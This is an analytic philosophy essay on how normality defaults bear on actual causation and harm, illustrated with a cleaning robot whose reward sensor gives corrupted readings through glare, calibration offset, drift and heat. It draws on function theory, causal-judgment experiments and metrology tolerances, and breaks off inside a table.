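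The same reply could help with the sensor. Perhaps a bare lens is normal in ordinary light, but a shield is the norm under a lamp this bright. The last row then turns into the first, and the missing shield is the cause. However, this norm has to come from somewhere other than the specification, which called for no shield. Halpern and Hitchcock warn against norms such as "a sensor should not cause corrupt rewards", which someone might derive from the sensor's purpose. A rule against causing problems can't help us find causes, because we have to know what caused a problem before we can tell whether anyone broke the rule. A rule that optical sensors need a shield above a certain brightness would work, since an inspector can check it with a light meter.

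Another solution is to make the designers' choice a variable. Let S be 1 if the specification omits the shield and 0 if it includes one, and let U = S. Suppose a competent designer who planned for work under the lamp would have included a shield, so the default for S is 0. In the order (S, L, U, K), the actual world is (1, 1, 1, 1), and the witness for the designers' choice is (0, 1, 0, 0). This witness is more normal than the actual world, so the designers' choice is a cause of the corrupt reward.

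The calculation assumes that U now typically follows the specification, whatever the specification is. Halpern and Hitchcock take the same approach in a story about two bodyguards who stage a poisoning. One puts an antidote in the victim's drink, and the other adds poison only after that. Because the poison depends on the antidote, Halpern and Hitchcock consider how typical that dependence is, as well as how typical poison is.

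With S in the model, whether the missing shield is a cause depends on the version of the definition. The 2005 version allows us to change S while testing U. The missing shield then has the same witness as the designers' choice, and both are causes. The 2015 version holds S at its actual value, so the only witness for the missing shield is (1, 1, 0, 0), in which someone fits a shield that the specification doesn't call for. That world is less normal than the actual one, so the designers' choice is the only cause. The robot's lamp work is not a cause under either version.

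This solution works only if the designers failed to meet a standard. If nobody in the industry shielded such sensors at the time, a modeller might set the default for S to 1, and the corruption would again have no cause. The modeller could then add a variable for the industry's practice, but that variable would need its own default. If the designers' choice stays exogenous, it cannot be a cause in the model, however poor the choice was.

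### The argument for a default

The case for including defaults in the definition of a cause rests on four premises.

1. Two situations can have equations of the same form and matching values for their variables, although people name different causes in them.
2. A definition that uses only equations and values has to give the same verdict in both.
3. People who judge the two situations differently are judging what caused the outcome, and they are not making a mistake.
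4. The relevant difference between the situations is in what is normal.

A definition of actual causation therefore has to use information about what is normal. For a reward sensor, this means specifying which of its states are intact.

In Halpern and Hitchcock's main example, an assassin decides at the last minute not to poison someone's coffee, but a bodyguard has put an antidote in it anyway. The person survives if there is no poison or if there is an antidote, just as a forest burns if there is lightning or a match. The lightning and the match both seem to be causes of the fire, yet most people would deny that the antidote caused the person to survive. Halpern and Hitchcock get this result by treating both poison and antidote as atypical. The antidote's witness is a world with poison and no antidote, which is incomparable in normality with the actual world, so the antidote is not a cause.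 The first two rows of the table show how such a pair might look for a sensor.

These premises don't explain why the normal state of a sensor should be the intact one. Hitchcock and Knobe offer a reason in their account, which holds that causal judgments serve to pick out good targets for corrective action. If the intact state is the default, the corrective action is to fit a shield in the case in the table's first row, and to keep the robot out of the lamp area in the second. But when both factors are at their defaults, this method identifies no target, although either action would work.

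### Invidious distinctions

Mill and Lewis object to singling out one condition as the cause, and their objection applies to the table too. Ned Hall agrees, and says that a complete inventory of a forest fire's causes, in the "egalitarian" sense of "cause", would include the oxygen and the dry wood as well as the lightning. A complete inventory for the robot would include the lamp work, the missing shield, the charged battery and the wire that carried the signal. On this view, the causes are the same in every row of the table, and the rows differ only in which causes different people would find worth mentioning.

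Halpern and Hitchcock replied that the equations are objective, while actual causation is for assigning responsibility. For the robot, an engineer could confirm that K = min(L, U) by trying the four combinations of lamp and shield, whatever the norms are. Halpern and Hitchcock expect critics to call their notion of actual causation subjective, socially constructed, value-laden, context-dependent and vague, and they accept all of these descriptions. But the choice of norms is still open to argument. For example, a lawyer who claims that a defendant caused harm has to defend the defaults behind the claim.

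The two sides agree about the causal structure, and they agree that practical interests influence which causes people select. According to Halpern and Hitchcock, they disagree only about whether "actual causation" refers to causes before or after that selection. This may matter little to an investigator for most cases in the table, since a report can give the equation as well as the verdict. It matters more when a flawed design has worked as planned. In that case, an egalitarian names two causes, and an investigator who reports only the verdict would leave out the two things that could have prevented the error.

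### Accounts without defaults

Thomas Blanchard and Jonathan Schaffer argue in *Cause without Default* (2017) that causal models don't need a distinction between default and deviant values. Fischer, in *Causation and the Problem of Disagreement*, divides their criticism into the claims that defaults are unnecessary, unclear and psychologically implausible.

Blanchard and Schaffer think defaults are unnecessary because the puzzling cases come from poor models. In one case, some flowers die that would have lived if the gardener or the Queen of England had watered them. Only the gardener's failure to water them seems to be a cause. Blanchard and Schaffer explain this with a rule that variables should not have values we are unwilling to take seriously. We don't take seriously the possibility of the queen watering the flowers, so they leave her variable out of the model, and the gardener's failure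 is the only candidate cause left.

Poor modelling may also explain the antidote case. Halpern and Hitchcock describe a solution that uses no defaults, and call it arguably preferable to their own. It adds a variable for whether the antidote neutralises any poison. There was no poison to neutralise, so the plain definition no longer counts the antidote as a cause. Blanchard and Schaffer require a model to include enough events to capture the "essential structure" of a situation. McDonald, in *Essential Structure for Causal Models*, objects that this leaves unclear which structure is essential, and proposes that a model must include any variable that partially mediates between others. Roughly, such a variable carries some of one event's influence on another, as the neutralising of the poison does.

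Neither remedy helps much with the lamp and the shield. We could add a variable for glare reaching the lens, but the glare would still depend equally on the lamp work and the missing shield, so both would still pass the but-for test. The alternatives are also less far-fetched than the queen with her watering can. An engineer can easily imagine a robot working elsewhere or a sensor with a shield, so both variables stay in the model and both factors are causes in all four rows. This solves the problem left by the flawed design, but the model no longer distinguishes the first row from the second, and we need another explanation for why people would.

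Blanchard and Schaffer attribute the influence of norms on causal judgments to bias: people have a concept of causation that is free of norms, but their feelings about broken rules interfere with its use. They also object that defaults are "close to a free parameter" that a theorist can set to get the desired result. Bebb (2021), in *A New Normal for Accounts of Causation*, argues instead that people who let norms affect their causal judgments are using the concept competently, but he concedes that most accounts that rely on normality do not analyse it. Nappo (2016), in *Causal Models and Default*, argues that normality orderings predict conflicting intuitions in cases where people's judgments are firm, and that no theory built on structural equations can be a complete account of what causes what.

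The objection that default states are unclear is less serious for a sensor than for the oxygen around a match, because a sensor has a written specification. But a specification can conflict with the purpose it was written to serve, so the problem remains.

McDonald's explanation of the judgments relies less on error. McDonald argues in *Norms in Actual Causation* that causation always holds relative to a range of possibilities. Relative to possibilities that include the robot staying away, its work on the lamp caused the corruption, whatever the rules were. On this view, norms only guide which possibilities people consider. People imagine that the violated norms were followed and hold everything else fixed. In the first row of the table, they therefore imagine a shield, see that the corruption disappears, and blame the lack of a shield.

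McDonald suggests two possible reasons why people don't also blame the factor that broke no norm. They may never consider an alternative to it, or they may consider one only after correcting the broken norms. In the second case, the shield is already in place, so it makes no difference where the robot works. The two explanations lead to different predictions for the flawed design, where no norms are broken. If people never consider alternatives to factors that broke no norm, they will name no cause. If they vary one factor while everything else stays normal, they will find that either change removes the corruption, and will name both factors.

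McDonald also questions the argument from the purpose of causal judgments. Hitchcock holds that once we know how everything in a situation depends on everything else, a further concept of actual causation is useful only if it includes norms. McDonald replies that the concept may be a product of how children learn about causes, whether or not it serves a purpose of its own. Children learn about causes partly from cues in single events, such as one thing touching another just before the second one moves.

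Fischer grants that Blanchard and Schaffer have answered the argument from pairs of similar cases, but thinks defaults are still useful when people disagree. What counts as a serious possibility depends on ideas about what is normal, so modelers who follow the rule against far-fetched values still rely on norms when they choose variables. Those norms are harder to see there, since a modeler may leave out a variable either because they think it makes no difference or because they think nobody should expect it to change.

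Suppose the robot's manufacturer says that the sensor never had a shield and the robot should have kept away from the lamp, while the office's manager says that the robot was doing its job and the sensor should have had a shield. If each leaves the other's variable out of their model, they will appear to disagree about how the sensor works. If they share the equation K = min(L, U) and state their defaults separately, they can see that they disagree only about what was supposed to happen. If the manufacturer also doubts that a shield would have blocked the glare, that is a dispute about the equation, and a test can settle it. Stating the defaults openly is therefore useful even to someone who thinks that causation does not involve defaults.

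### A default for the outcome

In *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) use a different kind of default. They give each outcome a utility between 0 and 1 for the person concerned, and add a default utility d, roughly how well off that person could expect to be. An event X = x harms the person if two conditions hold.

- H1. The actual outcome o has a utility below d.
- H2. For some alternative x′ and some better outcome o′, the fact that X was x rather than x′ caused the outcome to be o rather than o′.

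Causation here follows the 2015 version of the Halpern-Pearl definition, adapted to handle "rather than" claims and without a normality ordering. The default utility, d, is used only to judge whether the outcome was bad enough to count as harm. In one example, Batman considers giving Robin a set of golf clubs but keeps them. In another, he considers tipping a waiter but doesn't. Both examples have the same causal structure. Robin is not harmed, because he had no reason to expect golf clubs and d is therefore the utility of not having them. An American waiter can expect a tip, so d is the utility of getting one, and the waiter is harmed.

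Suppose a correct reward would have led the robot to clean the floor, and the office's owner gets a utility of 1 from a clean floor and 0 from a dirty one. If the owner is entitled to a clean floor, the default utility d is 1. Both the lamp work and the missing shield then harm the owner in every row of the table, including the one where no cause survives the normality test. If the robot was on loan and the owner had no claim to a clean floor, d is 0 and nothing harms the owner, even if someone forgot a shield that the specification required. The default utility helps decide whether there was a harm, but not whether to attribute it to the sensor or the robot.

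Beckers and colleagues contrast their account with one by Richens, Beard and Thompson, who use a default action instead. On that account, someone who takes the default action can never do harm. Beckers and colleagues object with the case of a doctor who prescribes the right drug to a patient, who then has a rare allergic reaction far worse than the original illness. The doctor did what any doctor should have done, but still harmed the patient. The flawed design raises much the same difficulty, because everything went according to plan and so nothing meets the definition.

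A default utility avoids this difficulty, but the verdict still depends on which alternatives the model includes. In another example from Beckers and colleagues, a self-driving car finds a stationary car in its path and steers into a safety fence, injuring its driver, Bob. If it had not steered, it would have hit the other car and injured him more seriously. Beckers and colleagues count the steering as a harm because, holding fixed that no collision happened, Bob would have been uninjured if the car hadn't steered. It is not a "strict" harm, which requires that the alternative would not actually have left him worse off. But Bob says that the car could have alerted him and that he would have avoided both the fence and the other car. If the model includes that option and he is right about his driving, the steering is a strict harm. The manufacturer had ruled the option out in advance because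 drivers take ten seconds to react and the crash was eight seconds away.

Beckers and colleagues also imagine a hospital whose AI system reads brain scans more accurately than doctors do overall, but misses an operable tumour that a doctor would probably have found, and the patient dies. The family compares the death with what a doctor would have achieved. The hospital replies that using the system was the best policy, and that the only fair comparison is with outcomes that were possible under that policy. Beckers and colleagues treat this as a dispute about the default utility, which their definition leaves the two sides to argue over.

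## Who or what sets the sensor's norm

So far, a sensor has counted as intact when it works as its designers intended. But a sensor's norm could also come from another source, which can change whether a sensor with the same error counts as intact. A sensor that has always been slightly wrong is a good test case.

Suppose the office fits the robot with a new dirt sensor that scores floors from 0 (filthy) to 100 (spotless). The robot receives a reward of 1 for a score of 90 or more, and 0 otherwise. The sensor has read three points too high since it left the factory. When the robot finishes cleaning a floor that deserves a score of 88, the sensor reads 91, so the observed reward is 1 when the true reward is 0.

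Let D be 1 if the floor falls short in this way and 0 if the robot gets it to 95. Let H be 1 if the sensor reads three points high and 0 if it is accurate. The equation is

Error = min(D, H),

which has the same form as the one for the lamp and the shield. The robot is supposed to get every floor to 90, so its poor cleaning is a cause whatever sets the sensor's norm. The high reading is a cause only if an accurate sensor would be at least as normal as this one.

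### Five possible norms

The designers meant the sensor to report the score a floor deserves, but their specification allows an error of up to five points because cheap optical parts vary. The office manager, who is the present user, uses the scores only to compare tonight's cleaning with last night's, and a constant error doesn't affect that comparison. The sensor usually reads three points high, and did so when the robot started work.

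| Source of the norm | What is normal for this sensor | Causes of the error |
|---|---|---|
| Designers' intention | An accurate score | High reading and poor cleaning, unranked |
| Written specification | Any score within five points | Both, with poor cleaning first |
| Present user's purpose | Any constant error | Both, with poor cleaning first |
| Usual state | Three points high | Poor cleaning only |
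| State when operation began | Three points high | Poor cleaning only |

The specification and the user's purpose allow the high reading but don't require it, just as the robot in the earlier example was free to clean under the lamp or elsewhere. The high reading is therefore still a cause, but it ranks second under Halpern and Hitchcock's method.

Every row assumes an error. That assumption depends on what the designers intended, because the true reward is the one they meant the floor to earn. Their intention therefore stays in the model even when something else sets the sensor's default.

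Some of these norms are less definite than the table suggests. A specification that allowed only two points of error would agree with the designers' intention. If the manager started paying the cleaning company a bonus for every score of 90, a constant error would begin to matter. The usual state depends on the comparison, since this sensor usually reads high but others of the same model may usually be accurate. McDonald mentions this problem of reference classes and the more general problem that an event can violate one set of norms while obeying another that applies equally well. The state when operation began is easy to establish from a log, but using it as the norm makes a factory defect the standard. This norm differs from the usual state only for a sensor that has changed over time.

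A modeller might try to combine the norms, as Icard, Kominsky and Knobe (2017) do in *Normality and actual causal strength*. They use a single notion of normality, on which an event is abnormal to the extent that it violates either a statistical or a prescriptive norm, but they leave open how to weigh the two. *Combining Probabilistic, Causal, and Normative Reasoning in CP-logic* (2015) criticises Halpern and Hitchcock's treatment of normality and introduces norms as a separate notion. Keeping the two apart avoids a practical problem here. A modeller who combined them without weighing them would have to call the accurate sensor and the actual one incomparable in normality. The accurate sensor could then no longer serve as a witness, and the high reading would no longer count as a cause, merely because nobody had settled the conflict.

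### Theories of artefact function

Philosophers of technology similarly ask what gives an artefact its function and so determines when it malfunctions. Artiga's *A Dual-Aspect Theory of Artifact Function* surveys the main answers. On intentionalist theories, an object has a function if someone designs, makes or uses it intending it to perform that function. This explains how the first zipper could have had a function, and how an amulet can have the function of warding off the evil eye even though no amulet has ever done so. But a totem pole may serve to strengthen a group's identity without anybody intending it to. Intentionalists also need a further reason to give designers' intentions priority, since the definition includes makers and users too.

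Selected-function theories instead define a thing's function by its history. *In Defense of Proper Functions* (Millikan 1989) defends a historical definition that was originally meant as a theory of what functions are, not as an analysis of how people use the word. Roughly, the function of a bodily organ is something its ancestors did that helped spread the genes responsible for it. A heart that can't pump is still supposed to pump, because that is what earlier hearts did. The definition also covers artefacts. On a simple version, a sensor's function is whatever earlier sensors did that led people to keep making them.

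Millikan argues that theories of function that ignore a thing's history fail when the thing cannot perform its function. Robert Cummins's theory, for example, identifies a thing's function with its contribution to a larger system. Artiga objects that a thing contributing nothing would then have no function, and so could not malfunction. Under Cummins's theory, a dirt sensor with tape over its lens would not be malfunctioning, because it would not be supposed to do anything.

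The historical approach has trouble with prototypes, which have no predecessors. Millikan's view may solve this problem. She holds that intentions have proper functions that match their contents, so a new sensor could get its standard from the intention behind it. Artiga's survey lists Karen Neander, who helped develop the selected-function theory for biology, as an intentionalist about artefacts, so not all defenders of selection extend it to sensors.

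Houkes and Vermaas (2009), in *Produced to Use*, start from use plans. A use plan is a series of considered actions in which someone handles objects to achieve a goal, such as putting water and ground coffee into a machine to make a fresh cup. They hold that a person can justifiably ascribe a capacity to an object as its function, relative to a use plan, if three conditions are met.

- The person believes that the object has the capacity, and that the plan achieves its goal partly because of it.
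- The person can justify these beliefs.
- The person has communicated the plan and these beliefs to others, or has received the plan along with testimony that its designer held them.

An object's function therefore depends on the plan for using it. Aspirin is a painkiller in one plan and a blood thinner in another. The high-reading sensor has the capacity for the manager's plan of comparing one night with the next, but not for a plan that rewards the robot at exactly 90.

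Houkes and Vermaas limit this relativity by defining proper use as carrying out a socially established plan, typically established because recognised designers made it and passed it on. Rewarding the robot would be the proper use of the sensor if the manufacturer sells it for that purpose. Designers keep a special position on this account because of their social standing and what they told people, so a purpose they never communicated would not count.

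### Designers who disagree, forget or are wrong

Suppose one designer wanted accurate scores, while another deliberately added three points because pale tiles tend to score too low. An intentionalist would have to say what the team intended as a group. *Doing Things with Things* acknowledges that intentionalism needs an account of collective intentions, but sets the issue aside. Houkes and Vermaas can look at what users were told. If, according to the manual, a score of 90 means the floor deserves 90, then accuracy is part of the plan, whatever the second designer intended. For a selected-function theorist, what matters is why the company kept making the sensor, not what either designer wanted.

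If nobody remembers whether the three points were deliberate, there may be a fact about what the designers intended, but an investigator may have no way to find it. A manual would preserve the use plan. Without one, users lose the testimony that justified their beliefs about the sensor, though they could test it and make a plan of their own. An investigator might still learn from sales and production records what the sensor was selected for.

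The theories differ more sharply when the designers have made a mistake. Suppose they chose an optical part that could never have produced accurate scores, so every sensor of this model has read high. Intentionalists can say that all of these sensors are faulty, just as they can say that an amulet fails at its function. Houkes and Vermaas explain malfunction partly by designers' mistakes, which undermine both the plan and the designers' standing as experts. Once users learn of the mistake, they can no longer justify believing that the sensor gives accurate scores, but they can still use it to compare one night with another.

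On a selected-function theory, giving accurate scores can't be the function of a sensor whose predecessors never gave any. If office managers kept reordering this model because it made their floors look good, reading high would help explain why the sensors exist. Reading high would then be the norm, and an accurate sensor would be defective. An investigator who adopted this norm would have to conclude that the high reading did not cause the undeserved reward.

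Artiga's own theory avoids that conclusion by combining the two approaches. An effect is a paradigm case of an artefact's function if people reproduced that type of artefact partly because of the effect, and someone in control designs, makes or intends to use the artefact for it. Flattering the managers meets only the first condition, as long as nobody intended it, and accuracy meets only the second, because no sensor in the line has ever been accurate. Neither is a paradigm function, so the theory does not settle which state of the sensor is normal.

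Perhaps no theory of function needs to settle who or what sets the sensor's norm. In another essay, Millikan calls it pointless to argue over the one correct analysis of function, and asks instead how clear and useful each notion is. *Functional analysis and the species design* (Neander, 2017) takes a similarly practical view of biology. Physiologists use a notion of normal, proper function to explain how bodies and brains operate, even though such functions lack the relevant causal power. In much the same way, a default matters in a causal model without changing its equations.

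### A short circuit and a vending machine

Psychological experiments can show which norms people use when they judge causes, but not which norms they ought to use. In *Cause and Norm*, Hitchcock and Knobe (2009) focused on whether norms matter even when there is nobody to blame. They described a machine that short-circuits if a black wire and a red wire touch the battery at the same time. The black wire is supposed to touch the battery, and the red wire is supposed to stay away from it. One day both wires touch it, and the machine short-circuits.

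Each of the 3,422 participants rated one of two statements from 1 (disagree) to 7 (agree). Agreement averaged 4.9 for the statement that the red wire's touching the battery caused the short circuit, and 2.7 for the same statement about the black wire. The 327 participants who said they were philosophy professors or had doctorates in philosophy gave average ratings of 5.3 and 3.5, so training did not remove the difference. However, *Causal Stories* reports that when 25 people had to answer yes or no, 28% denied that the red wire's contact had caused the short circuit.

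The wire example doesn't separate a norm of proper functioning from a statistical one, because a reader could assume that the red wire rarely touches the battery. *Causation and norms of proper functioning* (Phillips and Kominsky, 2017) instead used a vending machine that malfunctioned so often that people expected it to. The machine is in a university department and has three levers. Two deliver pencils, and the third delivers an eraser but often malfunctions and releases a broken pencil as well. A professor pulls the red lever, an administrative assistant pulls the black one, and later a student who needs a pencil for a test can't get one.

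The story had three versions. In one, both levers worked and both people were allowed to take pencils. In another, the levers worked but the professor knowingly broke a rule against faculty members taking pencils. In the third, nobody broke a rule, but the professor wanted an eraser and the red lever malfunctioned. Participants chose the cause of the problem from either the two people or the two levers, and could select both.

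Phillips and Kominsky recruited 403 people and analysed the answers of the 258 who passed all the comprehension checks. When the professor broke the rule, participants tended to pick the professor over the assistant, but they showed no similar preference for the professor's lever. When the red lever malfunctioned, they tended to pick it over the black one, but they showed no similar preference for the professor. The checks excluded more than a third of the sample, but the main results were the same under looser criteria.

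Participants also rated how likely the malfunction was, and they did not see it as a statistical anomaly. A fault can therefore count as a departure from the norm even when it is the machine's usual state. If the same holds for sensors, people would not leave a sensor out of the explanation just because it has always read high.

Rules for people can also outweigh statistics. Icard and colleagues describe a variant of the pen experiment in which assistants were allowed to take pens but never did, while professors were not allowed to but always did. Participants still tended to say that the professor had caused the problem and the assistant had not. *Following the FAD* presents evidence that current theories based on defaults and normality fail to account for some ordinary judgments because they give too little priority to injunctive norms (norms about what people should do).

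These results count against using the sensor's usual state as its norm, at least if the aim is to match people's judgments. They don't favour the designers over the specification or the user as the source of that norm, because participants were told what the norm was but not where it came from. Readers of Hitchcock and Knobe's story weren't told who decided that the red wire should stay away from the battery, and readers of the vending-machine story were told only that the lever's behaviour was a malfunction.

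### Blame, bias and the meanings of "cause"

Like Blanchard and Schaffer, some psychologists deny that norms belong to the concept of causation. On the bias view, people want to blame someone who broke a rule and exaggerate that person's causal role to justify the blame. On the ambiguity view, "cause" has two meanings, and people who say that the professor caused the problem often mean that the professor is morally responsible for it.

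Hitchcock and Knobe reply with the example of the short circuit, since a wire can't literally be blamed. They also tested a story with a good outcome. A hospital forbids a drug for kidney problems because of its possible side effects. A pharmacist confirms that the drug is in stock, a doctor approves it despite the policy, and the patient recovers. Participants agreed more strongly that the doctor's decision caused the recovery (3.9) than that the pharmacist's did (2.5), though there was nothing to blame anyone for.

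Clarke, Shepherd and colleagues, in *Causation, Norms, and Omissions*, are not fully convinced. They point out that "being to blame" has a broader sense that may apply to wires, as when a driver blames a flat battery, but they concede that this can't explain the hospital case. They also tried wording that made it easier to accept several causes. In their story, Greta drives through a green light, Rachel drives through a red one, and they collide. Participants rated whether each driver's conduct was "one of the causes" of the collision. Rachel's conduct averaged 5.96 out of 7 and Greta's 3.30, and telling participants that the collision had many causes made no difference. Still, about 38% agreed at least slightly that Greta's conduct was one of the causes.

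The best evidence for the ambiguity view comes from an experiment by Samland and Waldmann. A garden owner wants his two gardeners to use only one brand of fertiliser. One uses another brand, and the combination damages the plants. Breaking the rule made people more likely to name that gardener as the cause, but no more likely to name the fertiliser he used. We would expect this if people took "cause" to mean "is morally responsible for" when they judged the gardener, and gave it its ordinary meaning when they judged the fertiliser.

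Phillips and Kominsky repeated this experiment and got the same result, but they explain it differently. They also asked participants whether it was relevant to consider how things could have gone differently, and the answers followed the same pattern as the causal judgments. People seem to imagine the gardener acting differently without imagining a different chemical. The malfunctioning lever is also a problem for the ambiguity view, because a lever can't be morally responsible for anything. Phillips and Kominsky add that a defender of the view would need separate explanations for moral, statistical and functional norms, although all three have similar effects.

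Another experiment used the version of the vending-machine story in which no lever malfunctioned and nobody broke a rule. Some participants had to describe how the red lever could have worked differently. This raised their average agreement that the lever caused the problem from 8.6 to 20.1 on a scale of 0 to 100. Describing something else the professor could have done raised the professor's score from 18.2 to 33.0. Imagining alternatives affects causal judgments even without a broken norm, although most people still disagreed with both claims.

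*Causal Reasoning Across Agents and Objects* gives further reason to think that people judge agents and objects by the same process. Gonzalez, Gerstenberg and Phillips showed 105 people videos of one ball knocking another towards a pocket. Making the first ball look alive had no effect on causal ratings as long as this didn't change what would have happened without that ball.

The bias view has newer support. In *Causation, Norms, and Cognitive Bias*, Güver and Kneer (2025) ran five preregistered experiments with 2,688 participants and found that people judge someone to be more of a cause for breaking even a silly rule, such as one that lets people rollerblade on a footpath unless they are wearing a grey shirt. Breaking that rule has nothing to do with whether a rollerblader hits a pedestrian, so thinking about what would have happened if the rollerblader had obeyed it shouldn't make them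 seem more of a cause. The finding is therefore a problem for Hitchcock and Knobe's explanation of judgments about people. Güver and Kneer do not discuss norms of intended function, so their results don't explain the wire and the lever.

Silly norms can also mislead a modeller. Suppose the specification allows the high reading but requires a grey casing, and the sensor's casing is white. If the modeller uses one variable for both the casing and the reading, its alternative value is a grey, accurate sensor, which is more normal than the actual white one. The colour had no effect on the error, yet it raises the sensor from second place to an unranked tie with the poor cleaning. If the modeller uses separate variables, the colour is not a cause, because changing it would not remove the error, and the high reading stays in second place.

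### From judgments to a causal test

Even if people's concept of causation includes norms, it does not follow that an investigator's test should. Rose notes in *Folk Intuitions of Actual Causation* that many philosophers want a theory that fits ordinary intuitions, then tries to debunk those intuitions. McDonald accepts that an analysis should aim to fit them, but says it should also give causation the properties people take it to have. One of these is independence from what anyone thinks, which a definition like Halpern and Hitchcock's gives up.

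Norms may also affect fewer kinds of causal judgment than the experiments suggest. Danks, Rose and Machery point out in *Demoralizing causation* that nearly all of these experiments give people a written story and ask what caused the outcome. In two experiments of their own, participants instead saw a series of cases and estimated how strongly one thing influenced another. Moral considerations did not affect the estimates, even when the cover story was about someone trying to destroy a cure for cancer. An engineer who works out from the robot's logs how the reward depends on the sensor learns in much the same way. If the finding carries over to norms of proper functioning, the engineer's estimate should not depend on which sensor state the engineer considers normal.

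Hitchcock and Knobe's argument that causal judgments pick out good targets for corrective action is more relevant to a causal test than the ratings are. In another of their examples, Lauren is supposed to oil a factory's machines and Jane is not. Lauren forgets, and a machine breaks down. Either could have prevented this, but the factory relies on Jane doing something else, so sending her to oil the machines might cause new problems. Getting Lauren to do her job is safer. Likewise, if an electrician moved the black wire instead of the red one, the red wire might not be able to carry the same current. Restoring the design requires less knowledge of how the machine works and less coordination between the people who repair it.

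This argument holds even if the design isn't admirable. Hitchcock and Knobe imagine a corrupt company that makes overpriced dolls, where breaking the rules would disrupt production without being immoral. They also don't say that the cause is always the best thing to change.

For the high-reading sensor, the argument supports using the designers' intention as the norm, as long as the rest of the robot still follows the design. The reward program has a threshold of 90 because its programmers expected accurate scores. Making the sensor accurate would correct the rewards without changing the program, and it would not harm the manager's comparisons once the scores had settled at the new level.

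But suppose a technician noticed the high readings years ago and raised the threshold to 93, and the rewards have been correct ever since. If a colleague now makes the sensor accurate, as the designers intended, a floor that deserves 91 will earn 0 instead of 1. If the designers' intentions set the norm, the sensor is now intact and the raised threshold causes the error, but if the norm is how the robot has been working, the colleague's change causes it. Either lowering the threshold or undoing the change would correct the rewards. If the office's alarms and cleaning contracts also rely on the high readings, undoing the change is the safer repair, and Hitchcock and Knobe's argument then favours taking the sensor's long-standing state as the norm over the state its designers intended.

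## Drift and wear

Most real sensors change as they age, so an investigator can't judge them by one fixed error, as with a sensor that has always read three points high. Lamps dim and lenses scratch, so a sensor that was accurate in January may read too high by June even though nobody has touched it. "Intact" could then mean the sensor's condition when new, the condition people should expect at its present age, or any condition still good enough for the job.

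### Drift and permissible error

The Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology maintains the International Vocabulary of Metrology, which sets standard terms for the science of measurement. Its third edition defines instrumental drift (entry 4.21) as a continuous or stepwise change in an instrument's reading over time, due to changes in the instrument's own measuring properties. A note to the entry excludes changes in the reading caused by a change in the quantity being measured or in any recognised influence quantity, meaning something else that affects the reading, such as temperature.

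A rise in a dirt sensor's score is not drift if the floor has become cleaner. It is also not drift if the robot's motor warms the sensor and the score rises until the motor cools, as long as the engineers know that temperature affects the reading. Lasting damage from heat is a separate case. JCGM's *4.10 limiting operating condition* covers the extremes that an instrument must survive without damage, so that it still performs as specified once it is back in its rated conditions. These ratings help engineers decide whether the robot's heat is abnormal. If the sensor's rating covers the temperature that the motor produces, the sensor should have withstood that heat without lasting damage.

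JCGM defines "maximum permissible measurement error" as the most extreme error, relative to a known reference value, that specifications or regulations permit. To apply this limit to the robot, someone would need a floor whose correct score they already knew. JCGM advises against calling the limit a "tolerance", but American regulators use that word, and it is shorter. The third edition of the vocabulary dates from 2008. ISO's *International vocabulary of metrology (VIM)* (2026), a draft of the fourth edition that went to a vote in April 2026, keeps entries for both drift and maximum permissible error.

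The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes Handbook 44, a code for commercial scales, meters and similar devices that US states can adopt. An appendix to the handbook, *Fundamental Considerations Associated with the Enforcement of Handbook 44 Codes* (2025), states that no mechanical device is free of error. For devices whose error is likely to change with use, the handbook sets two limits on that error. The acceptance tolerance applies to new or newly reconditioned devices and is usually half the maintenance tolerance, which applies to devices in service. The maintenance tolerance is wider to allow for some deterioration, so that owners can use a device for a reasonable period before they have to recondition it. Glass milk bottles have only one tolerance, because their accuracy doesn't change with use.

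Under NIST's *General Code* (2026), the stricter limit applies, for example, to a device that entered service within the past 30 days and is having its first official test. Suppose a dirt sensor had an acceptance tolerance of 1% of full scale and a maintenance tolerance of 2%. If it read 1.5% high, it would fail a first test in its third week of service but pass a test in its third month.

In their work on reward tampering, Everitt and colleagues did not specify how wide the intended range of a sensor's behaviour should be. The NIST handbook sets such a range by compromise, with limits on error tight enough to prevent serious injury to buyers or sellers, but not so tight that devices become disproportionately expensive to make or maintain. Anyone who adjusts a device should still bring its error as close to zero as practicable, and owners should not deliberately set it near the limit. The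 handbook therefore sets a stricter standard for adjusting a device than for inspecting it, and a modeller could take either as the sensor's default.

### Half a point a month

Suppose the office replaces the robot's high-reading sensor with one that is accurate when new but drifts upwards by 0.5% of full scale a month. One night in month 3, when drift has reached 1.5%, the robot scrubs so hard that heat from its motor adds another 1%. The total error is then 2.5%, which exceeds the 2% tolerance.

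The floor that night deserves a score just short of 88. An error of two points would leave the reading just short of the 90 that earns a reward, but an error of 2.5 points takes it past 90. Let A be the error from ageing and T the error from temperature, both in points. Let K be 1 if the reward is corrupt. Then

K = 1 if A + T > 2, and K = 0 otherwise.

The actual world, written as (A, T, K), is (1.5, 1, 1). Without the drift it would have been (0, 1, 0), and without the heat (1.5, 0, 0). The reward would have been correct in either case, so both drift and heat pass the but-for test. Assume that running this hot is abnormal, perhaps because the sensor is rated only for lower temperatures. The verdict then depends on the norm for ageing.

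| Norm for the error from ageing | World without drift | World without heat | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, as in the calibrated state | More normal | More normal | Both are causes, unranked |
| Expected drift, 1.5 points by month 3 | Less normal | More normal | Heat is the only cause |
| Anything within tolerance | Equally normal | More normal | Both are causes, heat first |

Halpern and Hitchcock describe two ways of choosing a default, which give different results only if the sensor ages. The first takes a system's state at some starting time, which favours the calibrated state. The second takes the way a system evolves if nothing disturbs it. In Newtonian mechanics, a body's default behaviour is to keep moving uniformly, and the sensor's would be to keep drifting by half a point a month.

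"Undisturbed" is harder to define for a sensor than for a body in empty space. If grit from the floor scratches the lens, the disturbance comes from cleaning, which is the robot's job. Expected drift presumably means drift in normal use, but "normal" could mean normal for this sensor or for its model. Suppose other sensors of the same model drift half as fast as this one and read 0.75 points high by month 3. If their drift is the default, a world with 0.75 points of drift and the same heat is more normal than the actual one, and its total error of 1.75 points leaves the reward correct. The drift then counts as a cause again, because this sensor drifted faster than is normal for its model.

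By month 5 the drift is 2.5 points, which is now enough to corrupt the reward by itself. If the robot runs hot again while cleaning a floor of the same quality, the total error is 3.5 points. Even without norms, the two versions of the Halpern-Pearl definition give different answers about whether the heat is a cause. Under the 2005 version, we can suppose that the drift had been only 1.5 points. The heat would then have made the difference, so it is a cause. Under the 2015 version, the drift must stay at 2.5 points, and the reward would still be corrupted without the heat, so the heat is not a cause. It is not part of a joint cause either, since removing the drift alone would correct the reward.

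| Norm for the error from ageing | Causes in month 5, 2005 version | Causes in month 5, 2015 version |
|---|---|---|
| None, as in the calibrated state | Both, drift first | Drift only |
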